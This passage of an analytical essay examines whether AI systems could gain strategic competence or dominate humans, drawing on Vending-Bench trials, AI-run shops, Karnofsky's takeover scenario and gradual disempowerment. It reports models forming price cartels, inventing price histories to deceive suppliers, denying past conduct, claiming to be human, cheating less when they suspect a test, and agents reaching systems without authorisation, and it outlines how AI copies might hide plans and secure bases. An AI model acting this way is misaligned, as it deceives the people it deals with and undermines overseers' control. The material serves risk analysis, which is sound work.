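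The comparison with people is less clear. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times as much as the best model. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate AI would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though the trend may not stay linear. A person running the machine might also earn much less than this estimate. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports that in May 2025 Claude Opus 4 beat the human baseline on the original, simpler version of the test.

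General benchmark scores are an unreliable guide to how models rank on Vending-Bench 2. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recently took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. But Gemini 4 Carbon, the model it overtook on the index, came first there, so the two rankings aren't unrelated. The general factor in AI abilities may extend to running a business, with large exceptions.

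Newer models aren't always better. Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than Claude Opus 5, although the difference could be luck, because Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 on Opus 5's average. Fable 5.1's low score is harder to attribute to luck.

### Which failures have gone?

When Andon Labs began building the original test in late 2024, models had trouble carrying out a sequence of actions. technews recounts that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrongly concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. Today's best models no longer break down like this within a simulated year, and Andon Labs finds that they use their tools as steadily at the end as at the beginning. The test stops after a year, so it can't show whether these models have overcome the problem or would run into it later.

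Errors of judgement have been more persistent. GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The model once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, and it bought soda at $2.40 a can. Fable 5.2 had nearly the opposite fault. 新智元 reports that it suspected bankruptcies and complaints were tricks by its testers. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly and paid 40% more than others for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks excessive caution explains only part of its poor result.

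Trusting too much and suspecting too much are both errors in judging other people's intentions, so a shift from one to the other doesn't show that models have become better at telling an honest supplier from a dishonest one. The higher earnings of the best models suggest that some have improved, though Andon Labs also credits them with haggling persistently and looking for better suppliers, which are closer to diligence than to judging intentions.

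### Price wars, cartels and lies

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade, cooperate or undercut one another. Andon Labs had GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 play four games against one another. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus and $7,930 for Grok. All three earned less than they had alone, with GPT-6 Sol's earnings falling by 27% and Opus's by 12%.

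The models also used some political tactics. In an earlier arena game, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors toward expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied having done so. These small examples of building a coalition and misleading rivals support the inventory claim, that present systems already have every necessary ability in rudimentary form.

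Some of the lies were calculated. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another run, it claimed that its current supplier was giving it a discount, which that supplier had actually refused. The new supplier matched the price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. By that standard, these cases also fit Shi and colleagues' definition of strategic deception.

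But models didn't need to lie to succeed. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned more than any of the three models in the arena. Conduct also changed between versions of the same model. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. A model's conduct in the arena therefore reflects how its developers trained it to behave as well as what it can do.

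Inventing a price is also one of the cruder forms of deception. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks of AI deception. All tested for outright falsehoods, but only nine tested whether a model withheld important facts, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading. Someone who had to deceive the same people for years would rely heavily on these subtler forms, because a fact-check wouldn't expose them. Little is therefore known about how well AI can deceive in these ways.

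### Recovering from mistakes

Mistakes accumulate in a long venture just as dead ends do in training on long tasks. If each of 500 independent steps goes right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins everything, the plan succeeds only 0.7% of the time. But suppose that the system notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do lasting damage. The probability becomes

$$\bigl(1 - 0.01\,(1-r)\bigr)^{500}$$

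| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 95% |

An AI that repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes is left with as many as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. It could therefore make frequent errors and still carry out a long plan, which an AI that rarely errs but never notices its errors could not do.

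If 1% of messages in Vending-Bench 2 contained a fatal mistake, almost no run would survive 3,000 messages, yet the best models finish the year with a healthy profit. Either they repair most of their mistakes or most mistakes there do little damage. The second explanation probably accounts for much of their success, since a model that overpays for a crate of soda loses a few dollars and can find another supplier the next day. By contrast, people plotting to seize power may not get another chance if one recruit reports them.

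Mistakes aren't independent, either. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrongly concluded that its account had been hacked, that belief affected what it did next. Unlike bad weather or an unlucky delivery, a rival can make this worse by deliberately encouraging a false belief.

A final bank balance doesn't show how well a model recovers from mishaps, so researchers should measure recovery directly. They could insert the same mishap, such as a false entry in the stock records, into half of the runs and compare how soon each model notices and how much it loses. Duffy and colleagues' method for Diplomacy would suit this. It replays one important moment of a game 30 to 120 times, using about an eightieth of the computation needed for the same number of complete games.

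One of their experiments comes close to testing recovery. They set up a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one phase of negotiation to improve relations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved very little with either honest or dishonest arguments. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason or fairness, but a fake command from an administrator shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best of these. The other six powers were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and experienced human players would be unlikely to fall for a fake command. The experiment shows that some models are much better than others at repairing relations with a gullible opponent.

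### Real shops and a café

According to IntuitionLabs, trials with real customers began in mid-2025 with Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for several weeks. The agent, called Claudius, managed stock, prices and orders, and lost money at first. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts.

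A trial at the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 tested a small version of the AI chief executive that Barak and Edelman had imagined. One agent ran a vending kiosk with $1,000, and a second acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Journalists had manipulated the agent running the kiosk into giving its stock away, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The chief executive agent didn't prevent this. If both agents were susceptible to the same stories, one could do little to protect the other by supervising it.

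The journalists were trying to exploit the agent and could talk to it for as long as they liked, so the trial tests conduct against opponents better than most games do. They had little at stake and still won easily. However, the agent had poor defences against a threat that a human shopkeeper would handle with a simple rule, and developers can train models to handle it. By the end of 2025, the best models could run real vending machines at a profit, according to technews.

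In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to harder businesses. Luna, an agent powered by Claude, runs a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Another agent, Mona, received a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is an enthusiastic account of the café's first two weeks.

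By September both businesses were losing money. According to a report from the news site SFGate, relayed by Slashdot, the shop had no customers and little worth buying when SFGate visited. The rent is $90,000 a year, so Luna's initial budget would cover about 13 months of rent if none of it went to stock or wages. Andon Labs says that high rents and staff costs make both businesses difficult. It also says that newer models run them noticeably better and that it expects both to become profitable.

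No human manager has run the same shop with the same lease and budget, so it is hard to know how much of the loss AI caused. Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, also opened the shop to find out what an agent can't do, rather than to earn a good margin. Press coverage adds its own bias. Uuk and colleagues warn that striking findings about AI get more attention than null results, and reporters are likewise more interested in oddities, such as a live fish, than in routine successes, such as a correctly priced can of soda.

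Even so, the difficulty seems to have changed. The first shops made mistakes that show up quickly, such as selling below cost. The shop in San Francisco has to choose products that people in the neighbourhood will want and give them a reason to come back. An owner may need months to find out whether she chose well, and she can't easily tell whether the products, the location or the prices were the problem. If the difference view is right, AI should struggle with this kind of work. If later models make the same shop profitable, the continuity view will be the better explanation.

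### From simulations to real contests

A simulated supplier is a more limited opponent than a real one. Opus 5.5 improved its negotiating position by inventing a price history and faced no obvious penalty, but a real wholesaler might phone the previous distributor, warn others in the trade or go to court. The simulation tests whether a model can deceive someone in a single negotiation. Keeping a reputation for honesty while deceiving people is much harder, especially since people will check more carefully when the stakes are higher.

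Simulations can also understate AI's abilities. A model in Vending-Bench 2 has one machine and one starting budget, whereas a real AI system could run thousands of businesses at once, keep the few that succeeded and close the rest. Outside simulations, AI agents reached other organisations' systems without authorisation several times in 2026, including one case in which METR found hundreds of agents cooperating. Agents can therefore show persistence and coordination that a vending-machine test would not reveal.

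A further problem is that the newest models often express suspicion that they are being tested. Fable 5.2's reasoning during Vending-Bench 2 included details recalled from the paper describing the benchmark. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

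A small experiment suggests that such knowledge can change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison uses a single task.

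If the effect is real, it makes results from simulated contests harder to interpret. A model that treats its suppliers as fictional may bargain less hard and earn less than it could. It may also lie more than it would to a real person, or less because it expects someone to read the transcript. Real shops avoid some of this uncertainty, but they are slow and expensive to test, and nobody can repeat a trial under the same conditions.

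## Could AI dominate humans without any new kind of intelligence?

Models that struggle to make a shop profitable would be poor at outwitting a government. But AI systems might not have to outwit anyone. They could become more numerous and faster than the people who resist them, or people could hand over so much work and authority that they can't take it back.

### How many copies could run?

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes an AI system that can do everything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and nothing more. The danger comes from the vast number of copies its developer can run on the computers that trained it, because developing such a system takes far more computation than running it.

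He adapts his figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the system arrives around 2036. Training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, and each copy then uses $10^{14}$ per second. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the computation used for training could run

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{8}$$

copies for a year, or about 320 million. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

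The training run Karnofsky assumed is still far off, but AI seems to need much less computation to run than he assumed, at least for the tasks it can already do. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), a report for Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's capacity at about $10^{25}$ operations a day. Karnofsky's training run would have taken all of that capacity for about 270 years. With the computation he assumed each copy would need, the same capacity would have supported only 1.2 million copies. The report estimates that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

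Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on the chip memory needed to run many agents at once. The chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Karnofsky's 320 million is two to ten times what all those chips could support with the best models, and the chips are also needed to serve customers. This limit may not last long, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

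### What numbers and speed can do

Karnofsky assumes that the copies can plan as well as humans. His argument therefore shows that AI may not need superhuman strategy to dominate humans, but it doesn't show that current AI's strengths will develop into human-level strategy. Even a hundred million copies of current AI would lack some human skills. Denain and colleagues point out that humans can do many tasks that current AI can't do with any amount of computation.

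Running many copies of an AI helps most with tasks whose results are easy to check. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a way into a computer network, 100,000 independent attempts will almost certainly find one, and every copy can then use it. But if 100,000 copies each propose a political strategy, somebody still has to work out which proposal is good.

Speed has a similar limit. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects a leading company to be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, on 6% of its computing power. If thinking takes up a share $s$ of a project's time, thinking 50 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

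$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/50}$$

If AI made thinking about 50 times faster, a project that is 90% thinking would go about 8.5 times faster, but one that is half thinking would go only about twice as fast. Building an army takes much more than thinking. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* notes that software can spread almost instantly, whereas factory workers have to make every robot. AI could avoid this delay by taking over existing equipment.

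### What the argument assumes about coordination

Karnofsky sets motives aside by supposing that AI systems work together to overthrow humanity. He says little about how they would coordinate, except for a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to one another. Communication is probably the easy part, and METR has already found hundreds of agents cooperating. Karnofsky's AI systems would also have to hide their intentions and act at the right moment.

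A plan is harder to keep secret when more copies of an AI know about it. If each of 100 million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, their overseers could expect about a hundred warnings. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent, and perhaps none would reveal it. The same uniformity would, however, let developers learn about all the copies by testing a few, provided the copies didn't recognise the test.

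Karnofsky reasonably replies that a revolution needs no detailed plan that could leak. People who want to overthrow a government mostly hold back while an attack would be hopeless, and many join quickly once they see others rising. But each AI system would still have to judge whether it was time to act, and a premature attempt would alert the defenders.

He also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could dominate the rest. He answers that only the total strength of AI compared with humans matters. This is true only if systems built by rival developers side with one another against their own users.

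People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky therefore expects AI systems to look for a safe base. They might recruit people who would rent property and servers in their own names, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. They could then earn money and develop weapons until attacking the base looked too dangerous. Breaking into computers and earning money rely on things current AI does well. But recruiting people who might report the approach and deterring governments require strategic competence, because the AI systems would face opponents who respond to what they do.

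The size of the AI population may also be misleading. Grace points out that the threat depends on how much AI work is directed at taking power, and most of it will presumably go into assigned tasks. The system's owner gets the products of that work and the money from it. An AI system that can't own property or hold office may therefore gain little power by being useful, though people could change that by giving AI systems more authority.

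### How people could hand over control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and enforce the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is the more important protection, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

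AI's dominance could begin with ordinary work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Shops sell what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would lose those wages and, with them, influence over what shops sell. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would stop learning skills that AI would soon have, and eventually few people would be able to take the work back.

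A government that taxes AI companies would also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore taxpayers. Politicians might still formally make the decisions while AI advised them, drafted the laws and explained what the laws meant. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, but automated forces would remove that check.

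Trying to repair one part of this system can weaken another. If a government shares out the profits from AI so that people without jobs can live well, those people will depend on the government for their income, but it will need very little from them. Culture is not guaranteed to protect people either, because AI companions and news services may shape what they think is worth defending.

Humans could gradually lose control without anyone planning to disempower them. A manager may just want lower costs, and a minister may just want to keep up with a rival country. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. This could still be domination, even if people stayed rich, because they would have lost the ability to decide what the economy and the state were for.

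Grace notes that the usual argument for AI risk seems to apply to corporations too. They pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, yet they haven't taken control of the future from humanity. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests why they are a poor precedent. Corporations consist of people, who can resign or refuse, and they mostly depend on people to buy their products. Delegating to AI would weaken both restraints.

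### Where could people stop the process?

Because no single event marks the loss of control, people would need to notice it early. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation.

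All these measures require giving up something valuable, so firms would have a reason to evade them. A country that adopted them when others didn't might also fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

That doesn't make the process inevitable, because early on a firm can still hire people again and a parliament can still pass laws that companies oppose. Those options disappear when nobody has the skills to do the work and the police are machines. Keeping people in command of armed force might preserve the last check for longest, although countries that did this would be at a disadvantage against military rivals that didn't.

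*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped before AI became competent at strategy, people might hand over engineering and administration but keep choosing the strategy themselves. A few people would then probably control a largely automated economy and have little need for anyone else, so most of humanity would lose its influence to other humans rather than to AI.

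### The case for humans with tools

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater capability doesn't lead directly to greater power, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it and it can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a model may become much better at planning air traffic and still have no effect on an air traffic control system that people have tried and failed to modernise for decades. They add that AI has its effects when people deploy it, which gives governments and firms many chances to intervene.

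They also think that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, and that AI is one of those tools. Better AI therefore often strengthens both sides of a contest between AI and humans. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that, to take control, AI that pursues long-term goals would have to be stronger than future people assisted by AI that does short-term work.

Grace lists three advantages an AI agent might keep over a person with equally capable tools. People may be unable to build a tool with the same ability that isn't itself an agent. An agent can choose every step with the final goal in mind, while a tool handles only its part of the job. And an agent doesn't lose time passing work back and forth. Grace compares this last advantage to being quick at mental arithmetic, which helps in a supermarket but hardly matters when someone buys a house and has time to find a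 calculator. So human involvement would be a serious disadvantage in a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds, but would matter very little in a negotiation that lasts for months.

### When does a human in the loop help?

People with AI usually do better than people without it, but often worse than AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers. Human–AI teams outperformed unaided humans by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and humans checked little of the automated analysis. But the same researchers found the same pattern in an earlier review of almost entirely different studies.

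In that earlier review, team performance depended most on whether the human or the AI was more skilled. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was more skilled, but did worse than the better partner by 0.54 when the AI was more skilled. The venture-ranking result fits this pattern, since adding an investor's judgement made the best model less accurate.

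A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that AI makes the right decision a share $a$ of the time. A human reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors but also overturns a share $w$ of its correct decisions. The team is then right with probability

$$a(1-w) + (1-a)c$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $(1-a)c > aw$. The table shows how often a reviewer who corrects half of all errors can afford to overturn a correct decision.

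| AI's accuracy alone | Correct decisions the reviewer can overturn before she does net harm |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. If the people corrected a fifth of the AI's errors, they must also have overturned about 13% of its correct answers.

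Reviewers also tend to do worst when the AI is wrong, which is when they are most needed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong advice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people become less vigilant after seeing many accurate answers. An AI adviser that is nearly always right may therefore get the least scrutiny, even when it is badly wrong.

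People can learn to be better reviewers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found that AI's explanations were associated with better human–AI teamwork when people also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. This tentative finding is discouraging for strategy, where a leader may wait years for feedback.

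Dividing the work between people and AI seems more promising than having a person review all of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they can't say whether the division caused the improvement. Dividing the work also requires people to remain better than AI at some part of it. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended after AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything.

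These experiments all measure average performance, but a human reviewer may also be worth having to prevent disasters. A manager who makes a firm's prices slightly worse but stops its AI from secretly renting servers has preserved human control. However, the firm loses business to competitors because of the worse prices and gains little advantage over them from preventing the disaster.

### Can people trust the tools?

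The case for humans with tools assumes that people keep control of the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without particular difficulty, even if its goals differ from their own. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs. In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems people rely on for defence may be cooperating with the attackers, in which case better tools would make people weaker.

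Whether the tools would do this depends on their motives, but people have to trust them more for some tasks than for others. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to produce software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. A simple program can check the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Advice about whether to accept a rival's offer can't be checked this way. People with AI tools would therefore be strongest in technical defence and weakest in strategy, where they would have to trust the system or rely on their own judgement.

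### How the routes combine

A population of AIs could out-earn people and overwhelm their computer security largely by doing what AI already does well, at a greater scale and with fewer mistakes. To turn those advantages into lasting control over people who resist, it would also need strategic competence, though perhaps no more than a capable human has. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to defeat anyone, but it does require AI that is good and cheap enough to replace people across most of the economy and government. It depends mainly on what people choose to hand over to AI, though competition makes some of those handovers very hard to refuse.

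The routes also overlap. In the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely, people do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, and may put it in charge of robots and weapons. An AI system might need very little strategic skill if people had already given it servers, money and weapons, but it would need a great deal to acquire them against opposition.

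## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

To find out whether strategic competence grows out of what AI already does well, researchers need tests whose outcome is likely on one view and unlikely on the other. Coding tests don't qualify, because supporters of both views expect scores to rise.

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far is insufficient to determine whether and how today's capabilities would scale and generalise to a loss of control. They add that capabilities may interact in ways researchers don't yet understand, so it would be hard to tell when AI had crossed a danger threshold even if everyone agreed on one.

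### What each view rules out

It would be evidence against the continuity view if strategic competence stayed flat for years while models kept improving at everything else, and evidence against the difference view if it kept improving as a by-product of training on other things.

It matters whether a skill arises as a by-product of other training. Suppose a developer trained a model on a million negotiations and it became a good negotiator. That would support the training claim, that present methods can produce whatever domination requires. It would be poor evidence that skill at coding and mathematics leads to skill at negotiation, because the model would have practiced negotiating.

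| Question | If the continuity view is right | If the difference view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Among models released at the same time, do tests without opponents predict strategic scores? | About as well as one strategic test predicts another | Hardly at all, though strategic tests still predict one another |
| Does training on checkable tasks alone improve play against opponents? | Yes, even in new games and against new opponents | Only in games that resemble the training tasks |
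| Does AI forecasting level off at the top human level? | No, and AI also pulls ahead at predicting the effects of its own actions | Yes, except on questions that mainly reward speed and research |
| Over months of contact, can AI persuade people to make real sacrifices? | Yes, and newer models do it better | Its advantage fades with contact, and newer models do no better |
| Do long ventures fail less as models improve? | Every kind of failure becomes rarer | Careless mistakes become rarer, but misjudgements of people and strategy don't |
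| Does AI alone beat people who use the same AI? | Yes, eventually in strategy as well as technical work | In technical work but not in strategy |

Some of these outcomes have a third explanation. If people are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, forecasting would level off whichever view is right. The first, second and fifth questions are therefore better for telling the two views apart.

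### Does strategic skill follow general ability?

Answering the first question requires games that are new to every model. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that creates them. The program builds two-player card games from random combinations of hidden hands, betting rounds, auctions and other elements, and writes a rulebook for each. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches in 50 of these games. Ten models also played six games of other types, including a market and a negotiation.

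Models that did well in the 50 games also did well in the six new ones. This remained true after adjusting for people's votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), with a partial correlation of 0.90.

This seems to favour the difference view, since it suggests a strategic ability that a general score misses. But votes are a noisy measure of general ability, so adjusting for them removes only part of its influence. A single underlying ability could therefore still produce a high partial correlation. The models also differed widely in age, and with only ten of them the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

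A better version would compare models released within a few months of one another and measure their general ability with many tests that involve no opponent. It would also adjust for model size, because Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in benchmark scores appears to be mostly a proxy for size. And it would need more models. If ten models showed a correlation of 0.6 between general and strategic scores, the 95% interval would be about −0.05 to 0.89, which fits either view. With 40 models, the interval would be 0.35 to 0.77, but developers may not release 40 independent models in a few months.

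The models should also have finished their training. *APTBench* (2025) reports that the general scores of base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, poorly predict how well the finished models work as agents. This may be because acting as an agent is a separate ability, or because developers differ in how well they carry out the second stage.

### Does practice on checkable tasks help against opponents?

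To answer the second question, researchers could extend the experiment on identical copies of a model. One copy would get extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, another would get the same amount of practice against opponents, and a third would get neither. All three would then compete in the same contests.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a similar experiment with conversation instead of contests. They used the same algorithm to train copies of a small open model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on ordinary requests, and a separate model trained on human preferences scored its replies.

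| Benchmark | Before this training | After mathematics | After ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Practice in mathematics carried over fully to programming. On two conversation benchmarks, it produced 45% and 71% of the gain that direct practice did. Some of the improvement in conversation may have come from learning to give complete answers at all, because the experiment started from a base model. An experiment with contests should therefore start from a finished model.

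This design is useful because it compares transfer with direct practice. Almost anyone would expect a little transfer. If training on mathematics and code brought 70% of the benefit of practice against opponents, the difference view would be hard to maintain, whereas 5% would fit it well.

The continuity view depends on skills transferring from subjects like algebra to contests. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports transfer in the opposite direction, with training on games improving models' algebra scores by 21.8%.

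*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing with both new games and new opponents, because a model might have learned only the habits of the opponent it trained against. The paper cites an experiment in which Sarangi and Salam trained small models on tasks about what other people believe. The models got better at similar tasks but not at tasks with a different structure.

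One such failure wouldn't establish the difference view, since the training method may be at fault. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that an intervention on models' reasoning strategies significantly improved their performance on unfamiliar problems. Establishing the difference view would require transfer to contests to fail with several training methods.

### Forecasts, sacrifices, ventures and teams

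A test of whether AI's forecasting skill levels off needs a fixed point of comparison. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the share of questions a forecaster gets right doesn't measure skill, because it also depends on how hard the questions are. Researchers can only compare forecasters with one another. If the questions became less predictable, AI's accuracy could level off while its skill was still growing. Each round should therefore include the same older model and a panel of skilled people, so that researchers can tell a change in the questions from a change in the newest models.

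AI is already better than debate champions at changing opinions in a short chat, so more such wins wouldn't tell the two views apart. A better test would give participants enough money to matter to them and let a persuader talk to them for three months. Another persuader would argue the opposite case, and participants would know that they couldn't get back any money they gave up. The human persuaders should include experienced negotiators.

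In tests of long ventures, researchers should sort failures by type without knowing which model made them, and count how often each type occurs rather than its share of the total. Suppose an older model makes 90 careless mistakes and 10 misjudgements of people in a year, and a newer one makes 9 and 5. The newer model makes half as many misjudgements, but their share of failures rises from 10% to 36%, which could be mistaken for evidence of a lasting gap.

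An experiment comparing AI alone with people who use AI should give both sides the same model, harness and budget, and run the same contest at two speeds. If AI alone won only when moves were due within seconds, its advantage would be speed. If it also won with a week per move, people would no longer be adding useful judgement.

### How far should one result move a reader?

Suppose that a reader thinks the two views are equally likely. A test then has an outcome with a probability of 0.8 if the continuity view is right and 0.3 if the difference view is right. The reader's belief in the continuity view should rise to

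$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 73\%$$

If the test goes the other way, the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7, and belief falls to 22%. A reader who started at 20% would move to 40% after the first outcome and still lean toward the difference view. An outcome that is almost equally likely on both views, say 0.8 and 0.7, would move an undecided reader only to 53%.

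The probabilities are judgements. The figure for the difference view is as high as 0.3 because AI might do well in a test for reasons unrelated to strategy, such as weak opponents. People should write down their own figures before the test, because afterwards it's easy to believe they expected the result.

If the tests were independent, five results of this strength would raise an undecided reader's belief to 99%. But the tests might all depend on the same thing, such as how well a model understands a written rulebook. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, in which case all five come out the same way and amount to one test.

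| Tests that all favour the continuity view | Belief if the tests are independent | Belief if there is a 50% chance that they amount to one test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 75% |

In this example, ten tests that agree are weaker evidence than three, because perfect agreement makes it more likely that they all measure the same thing.

Overlap of this kind is common. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes that many benchmarks measure the same underlying ability. Each of its ten benchmarks correlated above 0.76 with this general factor, which implies that any two of them correlate at 0.58 or more. A reader learns more from tests with different weaknesses, such as a generated card game, a real shop and a long negotiation with people.

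### What can make AI look weaker than it is

Errors in testing can favour either view. A test that misses part of a model's ability makes the model seem to lack something, which favours the difference view.

Test results depend partly on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show what it can do. In the card games, less than 0.1 chips per game separated the four best models. But when Shadarevian and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a larger thinking budget, it won about 0.5 chips more per game. The gains in three other model families were too small to rule out chance. A test with a small thinking budget could therefore rank models wrongly or miss an ability altogether.

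The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that the harness can matter as much as the model. Metaculus estimated that specialised forecasting software was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to Astral Codex Ten. Researchers should test each model with a standard harness to compare generations fairly, and with the best harness available to find out what AI can do.

Tests can also be too easy. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated perfect play for 27 of their games and found that five leading models broke even against it. No future model can do better than that against a perfect opponent, so progress on those games would appear to stop. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as wide as on all 50, or 1.35 times after an adjustment for higher stakes. But even in the hardest games, each match was a single deal and models remembered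 nothing from earlier matches, so the games couldn't show whether a model would work out an opponent's habits over time.

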